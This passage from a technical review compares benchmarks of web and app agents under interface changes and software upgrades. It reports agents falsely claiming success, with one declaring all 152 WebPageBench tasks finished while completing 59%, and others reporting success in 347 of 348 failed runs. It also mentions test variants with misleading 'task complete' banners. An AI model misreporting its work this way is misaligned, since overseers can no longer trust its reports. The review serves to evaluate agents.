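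The two weakest models, which were also among the older ones, did slightly better on the old versions, while the other four did slightly better on the new ones. This is weak evidence that models do best on interfaces from their own time, because those two models' advantages on the old versions were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, well within chance for about 6,000 instructions per version. The old and new screens also came with different instructions, so one set may have been easier.

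In another experiment, training the model Aria-UI on 5,000 examples from old Android versions raised its accuracy on new versions from 81.4% to 88.4%. Training on 5,000 iPhone examples instead raised it to 87.1%, so most of the gain probably came from training on app screens in general rather than on old Android versions in particular.

A test of a single click, like a test on Mind2Web's saved pages, can't show whether the agent could finish a task, for example after a release reorders the pages or removes a function. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) notes a similar limit in TransBench's comparison of different apps. The paper's own benchmark has agents carry out the same task in several apps of one kind.

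### The same websites in six designs

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested agents on whole tasks. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interchangeable designs. Designs 1 to 5 run from the early web to today and draw on archived pages. Design 6 is a plain baseline that doesn't represent any period. The articles, products and 231 task goals are the same in every design.

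The designs also differ in how the sites work. The earliest encyclopedia design has its search box at the bottom of the page, requires an exact title and has no table of contents. The modern news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the modern shop shows pop-up advertisements.

Ishmam and Marino tested small open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) on 103 of the goals, running each goal three times per design. Some agents read the page's HTML or accessibility tree. Others saw a screenshot, either plain or with a number on each clickable element. The table shows the success rates for some of these combinations.

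| Model and observation | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 13.3% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshot | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
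| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, HTML | 28.8% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 32.0% | 26.2% | 30.1% |

How hard a design is for a model can depend on the input the model receives. Qwen-3 VL 8B did best on the oldest design when it read the HTML and worst on that design when it used marked screenshots. Old pages have simple code, but their layout can be hard to navigate by sight.

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents using images are more vulnerable to design changes than agents using text. Qwen-3 VL 8B's results support this, since they varied widely between designs, but Gemma's don't. Gemma's scores on its best and worst designs differed by about 7 points with either HTML or marked screenshots, and by less than 3 points with plain screenshots.

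Many of the differences for text-reading agents could be due to chance. If every task had a 20% chance of success in every design, the best and worst of the six scores would still differ by about 6 points on average. The actual gaps were 4.5 to 8.1 points, excluding Llama-3.1 8B, which solved almost nothing without training. The 18.8-point gap for Qwen-3 VL 8B with marked screenshots is far too large to be due to chance.

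Success did not steadily rise or fall with the age of the design. Among the ten combinations of model and text format, again excluding Llama, the modern design was the hardest in five and the second-oldest was the hardest in four. The best untrained model solved only 29% of the tasks, against a human baseline of 97%, so stronger agents may cope better with all six designs.

### Training on one design or several

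An agent that starts without stored artefacts can still have habits its model learned from an older interface. Ishmam and Marino tested this by training smaller models on the actions, reasoning, plans and notes from successful runs by a stronger model, GPT-5. A person refined a written plan for each training task on one interface design, and GPT-5 then followed that plan on all six designs. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B when it read the accessibility tree.

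| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design barely helped on that design and roughly halved success on the modern one. Training on five designs helped on all five and on design 6, which was not in the training data.

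Part of the gain may come from the number of training runs rather than the variety of designs. Training on five designs used about five times as many runs as training on one, and Ishmam and Marino found that this kind of training kept improving as they added runs. A fairer comparison would use the same total number of runs for one design as for five.

The results also depend on the model. Training on design 1 cut Qwen-3 4B Thinking's success rate on that same design from 29.1% to 14.6%, so a mismatch between behavior learned on design 1 and the new pages can't be the only cause of its losses on other designs.

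### Changing one control at a time

The six designs differ in so many ways that a failure rarely has an obvious cause. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers change one thing at a time. It has six Russian-language practice sites, including a shop, a hotel search and a rail-ticket service, and 65 tasks, 25 of which were used to make 87 variants. In one rail task, for example, the user picks the date from a pop-up calendar. A variant replaces the calendar with the browser's standard date field but keeps the same instruction and conditions for success.

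The paper describes 82 of the 87 variants as changing exactly one control, but 12 of these only switch the site to a dark theme. The other 70 replace a control such as a calendar or a guest counter. The remaining five variants change three controls together.

The checker reads the site's event log. Every type of calendar logs the same event when the user selects a date, so the same checker works for all of them.

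The published results don't show which controls make tasks harder, though the benchmark could. Emelyanov and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and scaffold, once each, and merged the results for original tasks and variants into a single score. They define a sensitivity gap, the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on their variants, but don't report it for any control.

The gap between success rates on the originals and the variants also needs to be corrected for how many variants each task has. In the paper's examples, the hotel task has three variants with other date controls, while the rail task has two. An agent that always solves the hotel task and never solves the rail task, whatever the control, would solve 50% of the originals and 60% of the variants, a 10-point difference that the controls didn't cause. Comparing each variant with its own original would avoid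 this.

The published scores again show that how an agent observes the page affects how many tasks it solves. Qwen3.8-27B solved 74% to 76% of the tasks when it received the page's structure and a screenshot, but only 48% from screenshots alone.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) do report results for separate changes. They tested seven agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. They varied the apps' appearance and content through changes such as a dark theme, an ornate font, German text and misleading descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% depending on the variation. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, did worse with the dark theme. German text helped some agents and hurt others.

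Kimi-VL had the widest range, averaging 63% in one variation and 4% in another. But some variations contain deliberately misleading text that an ordinary release wouldn't add, such as a banner with a false message that the task is already complete.

Ullrich and colleagues also report that success varied more across variations than within one, and for three of the agents the standard deviation more than doubled. Some increase is nearly inevitable, because combining runs from several conditions adds any differences between the conditions to the ordinary variation between runs, so the size of the increase is more informative.

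### GitLab did not get harder

El Hattami and colleagues used GitLab's official upgrade procedure to move the benchmark's site from version 15.7 to 16.11 and then to 18.9, keeping its projects and users. On each version, SKILL.nb, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory each started fresh and attempted the 180 GitLab tasks.

All three systems did better on both newer versions. In the table, the scores for version 15.7 come from the first round of the main benchmark, in which the systems could also learn from tasks on other sites.

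| System | GitLab 15.7 | GitLab 16.11 | GitLab 18.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 54.4% | 61.7% | 61.1% |
| ReasoningBank | 45.2% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 40.0% | 48.3% | 48.9% |

The scores in the first column are the least certain. Agent Workflow Memory's 40.0% is one of the scores that match older published results for a different model. ReasoningBank's 45.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 180, since 81 would be 45.0% and 82 would be 45.6%.

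SKILL.nb solved 13 more tasks on version 16.11 than on 15.7. Under the corrected McNemar test, that gain would be significant only if at most 37 tasks had different results on the two versions, and El Hattami and colleagues don't report how many did. Even an unpaired comparison makes a loss of more than about three points unlikely. The upgrade probably didn't make the tasks much harder for SKILL.nb, but whether it made them easier is less clear.

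El Hattami and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. Newer versions may give browser code more stable markers, such as the test identifier on the "History" button, and may look more like the GitLab pages in the model's training data. The researchers drew the first explanation from reading run logs and offered the second as a conjecture, but tested neither.

A tester could check whether the test identifiers help by removing them from version 18.9 and leaving the visible page unchanged. If success stayed the same, clearer labels or a better layout would be a more likely explanation. Checking whether familiarity matters would require several models trained on data from different periods. If it does, models with older training data should gain less from the newer versions, or even do worse on them.

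The checker may also have become more lenient when the team adapted it to the new versions, which would raise scores without any change in the agents' work. The human check suggested earlier could rule this out only if it included some tasks that the agents completed incorrectly.

All three systems also learn as they go, so a higher score could mean that the new pages are easier to use or easier to learn from. Testing CodeAct, which stores nothing, would have separated these effects, but El Hattami and colleagues left it out of this experiment.

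### Why each version needs its own baseline

Whether an upgrade makes a task harder depends more on whether it changes something the agent relies on than on how much it changes. Suppose GitLab swaps the positions of the reviewer and assignee dropdowns but keeps their labels. An agent that reads the labels should be unaffected, but one that has learned to expect the reviewer field in the lower position may choose the wrong person. Moving the reviewer field to a second page would add a step for every agent, while a clearer label could help all of them.

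The combined effect of many such changes is hard to predict, so a tester has to measure it. Suppose an agent with stored workflows solves 50% of its tasks on the old version and 45% on the new one. A fresh agent's score on the new version helps show whether the old workflows are responsible for the drop. If the fresh agent solves 60%, the old workflows lower the success rate by 15 points. If it solves only 35%, the new version is hard and the old workflows still add 10 points.

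The agent's own reports can't replace this test. On WebPageBench, GPT-5.6 Luna with the OpenManus scaffold declared all 152 tasks finished but completed only 59% of them.

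## Does what an agent learned on the old version still work after an upgrade?

An upgrade can break the steps an agent saved for a task without making the task any harder. Software testers faced this problem long before agent developers did, in scripts that check a website by clicking through it. Each step in a script first has to find the right element on the page using a locator, a rule such as "the element with the identifier `login-btn`" or "the third link in the second box". If a new release changes the identifier or moves the link, the script finds nothing or clicks the wrong thing, even though a person might hardly notice the difference.

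### How web test scripts break

Some methods, such as ROBULA+ (2016), generate locators meant to survive changes in a page's structure. Others repair a script after it fails. WATER (2011) uses the structure of the new page to find the lost element, and a 2018 method by Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah uses the element's appearance. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) point out in *SkillShift-Bench* that an agent's saved skills have a further problem. A test script always runs the same steps, but an agent chooses which skill to use and may pick one that no longer suits the page.

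In *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) turned Mind2Web's human demonstrations from 2023 into scripts and selected the longest one for each of 120 websites. When they ran these on the live sites in late 2024, all 120 failed. They then repaired each script by hand until it passed at least twice, and recorded every cause of failure. The table shows the most common causes; a script could have several.

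| Cause | Scripts affected |
|---|---|
| Fragile or ambiguous locator | 99 |
| Minor page change, often a side effect of other work | 69 |
| Outdated test data, such as a fixed date | 42 |
| Steps that no longer match the site's workflow | 30 |
| Testing software can't find some kinds of element | 29 |
| Testing software acts before the element is ready | 26 |

Better locators would help most of these scripts, but they wouldn't be enough to fix the 30 whose steps had gone out of date. For example, if a shop adds a delivery page before the payment page, the script needs a new step.

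The failure of all 120 scripts overstates the effect of website changes. The scripts came from saved pages, so nobody could check that they had ever worked on the 2023 sites. Some faults in the testing software would have stopped them in 2023 too, and longer scripts had more steps that could fail.

The follow-up is better evidence because every repaired script had passed at least twice. Within six months, 81.7% had broken again, mostly for similar reasons. If scripts broke at a steady rate, half would have failed after about two and a half months. A workflow stored as browser code has the same weakness unless the agent can notice that the code has failed and finish the step another way.

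### Upgrading GitLab with the old store in place

SKILL.nb's gates and fallback should allow that. El Hattami and colleagues tested this on the 180 WebArena-Verified tasks that involve only GitLab. About 132 of them concern projects, repositories, groups or members, 40 concern issues, 20 concern files or templates, and 17 concern merge requests or reviews, with some overlap. The upgrade changed pages that many of these tasks use. GitLab 16.0 introduced new navigation and a new default editor, and 16.11 rearranged the project overview.

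The reuse test worked as follows:

1. Each system started with an empty store on GitLab 15.7 and learned as it worked through the tasks.
2. The testers saved a copy of its store.
3. They upgraded the site to versions 16.11 and 18.9, keeping its data.
4. Before every task on a new version, they restored the saved store. The agent could adapt during the task, but the testers discarded any lasting changes afterwards.

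They compared reuse on the two new versions with fresh starts on all three, which makes five conditions.

Code that finds the commit-history link described earlier by its exact text, "48 Commits", will fail as soon as someone adds a 49th commit, even without an upgrade. Code that uses the link's class, `stat-link`, can still work after new commits but won't find the "History" button in version 16.11, which has a different class. Code written for 16.11 could look for the word "History" and still work on 18.9, but code that clicks a saved position would miss the button because it moved. The test identifier added in 18.9 doesn't help code written earlier. The written instruction "open the project's commit history" remains valid on all three versions, although the agent has to find the right control each time.

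The table shows the share of tasks each system solved with a fresh start and with its old store.

| System | 16.11: fresh → reused | Change in points | 18.9: fresh → reused | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% → 60.0% | −1.7 | 61.1% → 61.7% | +0.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% → 41.1% | −10.6 | 50.0% → 38.9% | −11.1 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% → 33.9% | −14.4 | 48.9% → 34.4% | −14.4 |

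Agent Workflow Memory solved 26 fewer tasks with its old store on each new version. This loss is significant at the 5% level under the corrected McNemar test, no matter which tasks changed outcome. ReasoningBank solved 19 fewer on one version and 20 fewer on the other, and these losses are also significant unless roughly half of the 180 tasks changed outcome.

Comparing results before and after the upgrade would hide most of this loss. Agent Workflow Memory's score fell only from 40.0% on version 15.7 to 34.4% on version 18.9 with the same store.

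### Is the old memory worse than no memory?

El Hattami and colleagues describe these losses as negative transfer, meaning that earlier experience makes the agent do worse. But the agents that started with no memory kept what they learned from each task on the new version, while the agents with old memory stores lost every update to those stores. Some of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of new lessons rather than the harm from old ones.

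Both systems lost about as much on 16.11 as on 18.9. If outdated advice were the only cause, the losses might be larger on 18.9, which has had more time to diverge from 15.7. The redesign in version 16 may have caused nearly all the losses, or the ban on updates may have lowered the agents' performance on any version.

Running the frozen stores on GitLab 15.7 would show how much the ban lowers performance without an upgrade. Running an agent without memory on the new versions would show whether old memory is worse than none. CodeAct, which has no memory, solved 31.2% of the GitLab tasks on version 15.7. Both older systems solved more than that on the new versions with outdated memory, though those versions may be easier.

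Outdated advice probably caused some of the failures. El Hattami and colleagues found memories that still relied on old element identifiers or the old page layout, although they don't report how many failures these caused. Agent Workflow Memory lost 3 to 4 points more than ReasoningBank, as one would expect because it stores specific actions while ReasoningBank stores more general lessons, but the difference could be chance.

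### Why an agent follows outdated advice

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that old experience can be worse than none. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client that agents control with commands instead of clicks. Each has versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stores an event's participants in a field called `attendees`, and the other stores them in `guests`. If the agent uses the wrong field, the calendar accepts the command but saves the event without participants.

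The experiment tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, under three conditions. In the first two, an agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. In the third, it did the later task without earlier experience.

The documentation sometimes left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. In those cases, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with experience of the same version in 100%, and those with experience of the other version in 23%. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in at least 88% of tasks, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

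Agents with experience, whether current or outdated, searched the documentation before their first command that changed something in at most 6% of runs. When the meaning of a number had changed, agents without experience searched in 70% of runs. Seeing a correction often did not help. Some agents received a definition of the calendar command that listed `guests` and still wrote `attendees`. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

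A memory system may not detect the problem either. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a memory can fit the type of task and still rest on an assumption that is no longer true. The user's request is the same after an upgrade, so a search for similar requests will still find the outdated memory.

These results probably overstate the danger for computer-use agents, because Xu and colleagues designed their services to accept outdated commands without an error. A missing button, by contrast, usually stops an agent and gives it a reason to look again. The closest equivalent on a web page would be the earlier hypothetical example of GitLab swapping its reviewer and assignee fields, since the form would still accept the wrong choice.

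Telling the agents that the service had been updated barely helped. Making them check the result after each change helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. In another test, the researchers wrote the earlier history themselves and included one checking step. This removed most of the harm, because the agents copied the check along with the command. This result supports storing checks with steps, as SKILL.nb does.

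### How large a loss could the GitLab test have missed?

With its old store, SKILL.nb solved three fewer tasks than with a fresh start on version 16.11 and one more on 18.9. Such small differences don't prove that the upgrade did no harm, because a test with few tasks can miss a real loss. A better approach is to choose the largest loss that would be acceptable and calculate how many tasks it takes to rule out anything larger:

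number of tasks ≥ (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × *d* / Δ²

Here Δ is the loss to rule out, and *d* is the share of tasks whose outcomes differ between the two conditions. The *z* values are 1.645 and 0.84 for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of Δ if there is no actual loss.

If 15% of tasks changed outcome, a study would need about 370 tasks to rule out a loss of 5 points. Under the same assumption, the 180 GitLab tasks are enough to rule out a loss of about 7 points.

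El Hattami and colleagues report only totals, so the 15% is an assumption. In the main benchmark, SKILL.nb and ReasoningBank had different outcomes on about 25% of tasks. At that rate, ruling out a 5-point loss would take about 620 tasks, and 180 tasks could rule out only a loss of about 9 points or more.

With 15% of tasks changing, the observed scores also put a one-sided 95% limit on the loss of about 6 points on 16.11 and 4 points on 18.9. These limits are somewhat optimistic because tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Combining the two versions wouldn't give 360 independent tasks, since both tests used the same tasks and store.

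The evidence that SKILL.nb lost less than ReasoningBank is stronger than the evidence that it lost nothing. If 15% of tasks changed outcome for each system and the two sets of changes were independent, the difference between their losses would be significant on both versions. At 25%, it would be significant only on version 18.9.

The totals also hide which tasks changed, so the net gain of one task on 18.9 could conceal several that SKILL.nb lost.

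Even if SKILL.nb lost nothing, its old workflows may not have been useful on the new versions, since a fresh start did about as well. The agent may have rejected most of the stored code and worked from the written instructions or the goals alone. The share of steps that still ran as code and the tokens used per task would show whether the workflows saved any effort. Repeating the upgrade without the gates, and again without the fallback, would show whether either one prevented a loss. The experiment covers only one application, one model and one task order. It also excludes lasting repairs, so it doesn't show how quickly any of the systems would recover if they could update their stores after the upgrade.

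### Skills from much older versions

Chen, Zhou and Li tested whether agents could reuse skills across a larger gap between versions. The agents learned on GitLab 12.0 and on version 1.9.3 of Magento, a program for running online shops, then worked on GitLab 16.0.6 and Magento 2.4.6. For WordPress, a program for publishing websites, the researchers kept the same version but changed the theme. The benchmark has 355 tasks across the three programs. The systems tested include some described earlier and WALT, which learns reusable tools for a website.

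| System | Old version or theme | New version or theme | Old version or theme with a blocking pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 50.1% | 41.3% | 22.5% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 24.4% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 25.5% |

All four systems did worse on the new versions, by 6 to 17 points. The main comparison has no agent that starts fresh on the new version, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from outdated skills and how much from harder interfaces.

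The records of skill use suggest that outdated skills were only part of the problem. On the new versions, ASI called a skill about 10 times per 100 tasks, and only one or two of those calls failed with an error. Even if every call had ruined its task, that would not fully explain a 12-point drop. ASI also used its skills less often than before, so it may have lost some of their benefit. SkillWeaver called skills much more often, about 145 times per 100 tasks, and only about three of those calls failed. But a skill can run without an error and still do the wrong thing, so the error counts don't include all the harm.

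A blocking pop-up on the old version lowered success rates more than the upgrade did. It covered the page until the agent closed it, and cut each system's success rate by at least 19 points. Real releases can also add such pop-ups, for example to announce new features. Repairing the stored locator won't help if the right button is there but a pop-up keeps the agent from clicking it.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing actions more carefully without changing the stored skills. Their method proposes up to two actions at each step, checks which are possible on the current page, and has a language model choose between them. With ASI's skills, it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 33.2% when pop-ups appeared on the old version. On the new version without pop-ups, the rate rose only from 42.8% to 43.3%. Checking whether an action is possible evidently isn't enough when the route through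 the program has changed.

Research on software tools that change also gives mixed results. MCPEvol-Bench tests agents on altered versions of 123 tool servers, and adding memory reduced the drop in success, according to Xu and colleagues' summary. In ProEvolve, records from earlier versions reduced the number of tool calls but didn't raise success, and in several settings they lowered it.

### Updating saved instructions before they fail

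A maintainer could update the stored instructions as soon as a new version appears, instead of waiting for a failure. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make these updates for software projects. The instructions, called skills, list the commands, settings and scripts a coding agent should use in a project. After a release, the agent can load an outdated skill and get no warning.

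The benchmark covers 105 releases of 57 projects. For each release, an agent received the official patch, which lists every change to the project's code, and the skills for the old version. It had to correct the outdated lines in the skills and leave the valid ones alone. Reviewers had already used the patch to identify the outdated lines, a median of 92 per release.

The F1 score combines recall, the share of outdated lines that the agent changed or deleted, and precision, the share of its changes that affected outdated lines. The table gives the average F1 over three runs per release, along with two figures that help explain it.

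| Model | F1 | Runs that found every affected file | Lines changed per outdated line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.9% | 1.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 78.1% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 69.2% | 2.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 25.7% | 0.60 |
| Doubao Seed 2 Pro | 39.8% | 10.5% | 0.42 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 0.30 |

If a skill set had 92 outdated lines and an agent with an F1 of 70% changed 92 lines, about 64 of those changes would be to outdated lines. The agent would miss about 28 outdated lines and change about 28 that were not outdated. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, 74.6%, but changed nearly three lines for every outdated one. MiniMax-M2.5 changed less than a quarter of the outdated lines.

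Even when told which files needed changes, the agents still missed outdated lines or changed the wrong ones. Duan and colleagues tested this on 20 of the hardest releases, where naming the files raised the average F1 from 32.8% to 45.0%.

The score counts any change to a line outside the outdated set as a mistake, even harmless rewording, and it doesn't measure whether the replacement text is correct. When two language models judged the finished skills, they ranked GPT-5.4 second instead of third, but one of the judges was GPT-5.4.

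Duan and colleagues deliberately chose releases that made some instructions outdated, so the results don't show how often upgrades do this. They also didn't test the updated skills on real tasks. In a separate test on ten projects, the original skills raised the quality of GPT-5.4's work from 5.9 to 8.7 out of 10. Skills can therefore be worth maintaining, but the study didn't measure how much harm outdated skills do.

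Updating a web workflow would often be harder, because website owners rarely publish patches. GitLab is an exception, since much of its code is public. A maintenance agent could learn from the code that the commit history now has its own button, then correct the stored step before anyone runs it. It would still have to try the new step on the upgraded site, because a patch doesn't show whether the agent can find and click the button.
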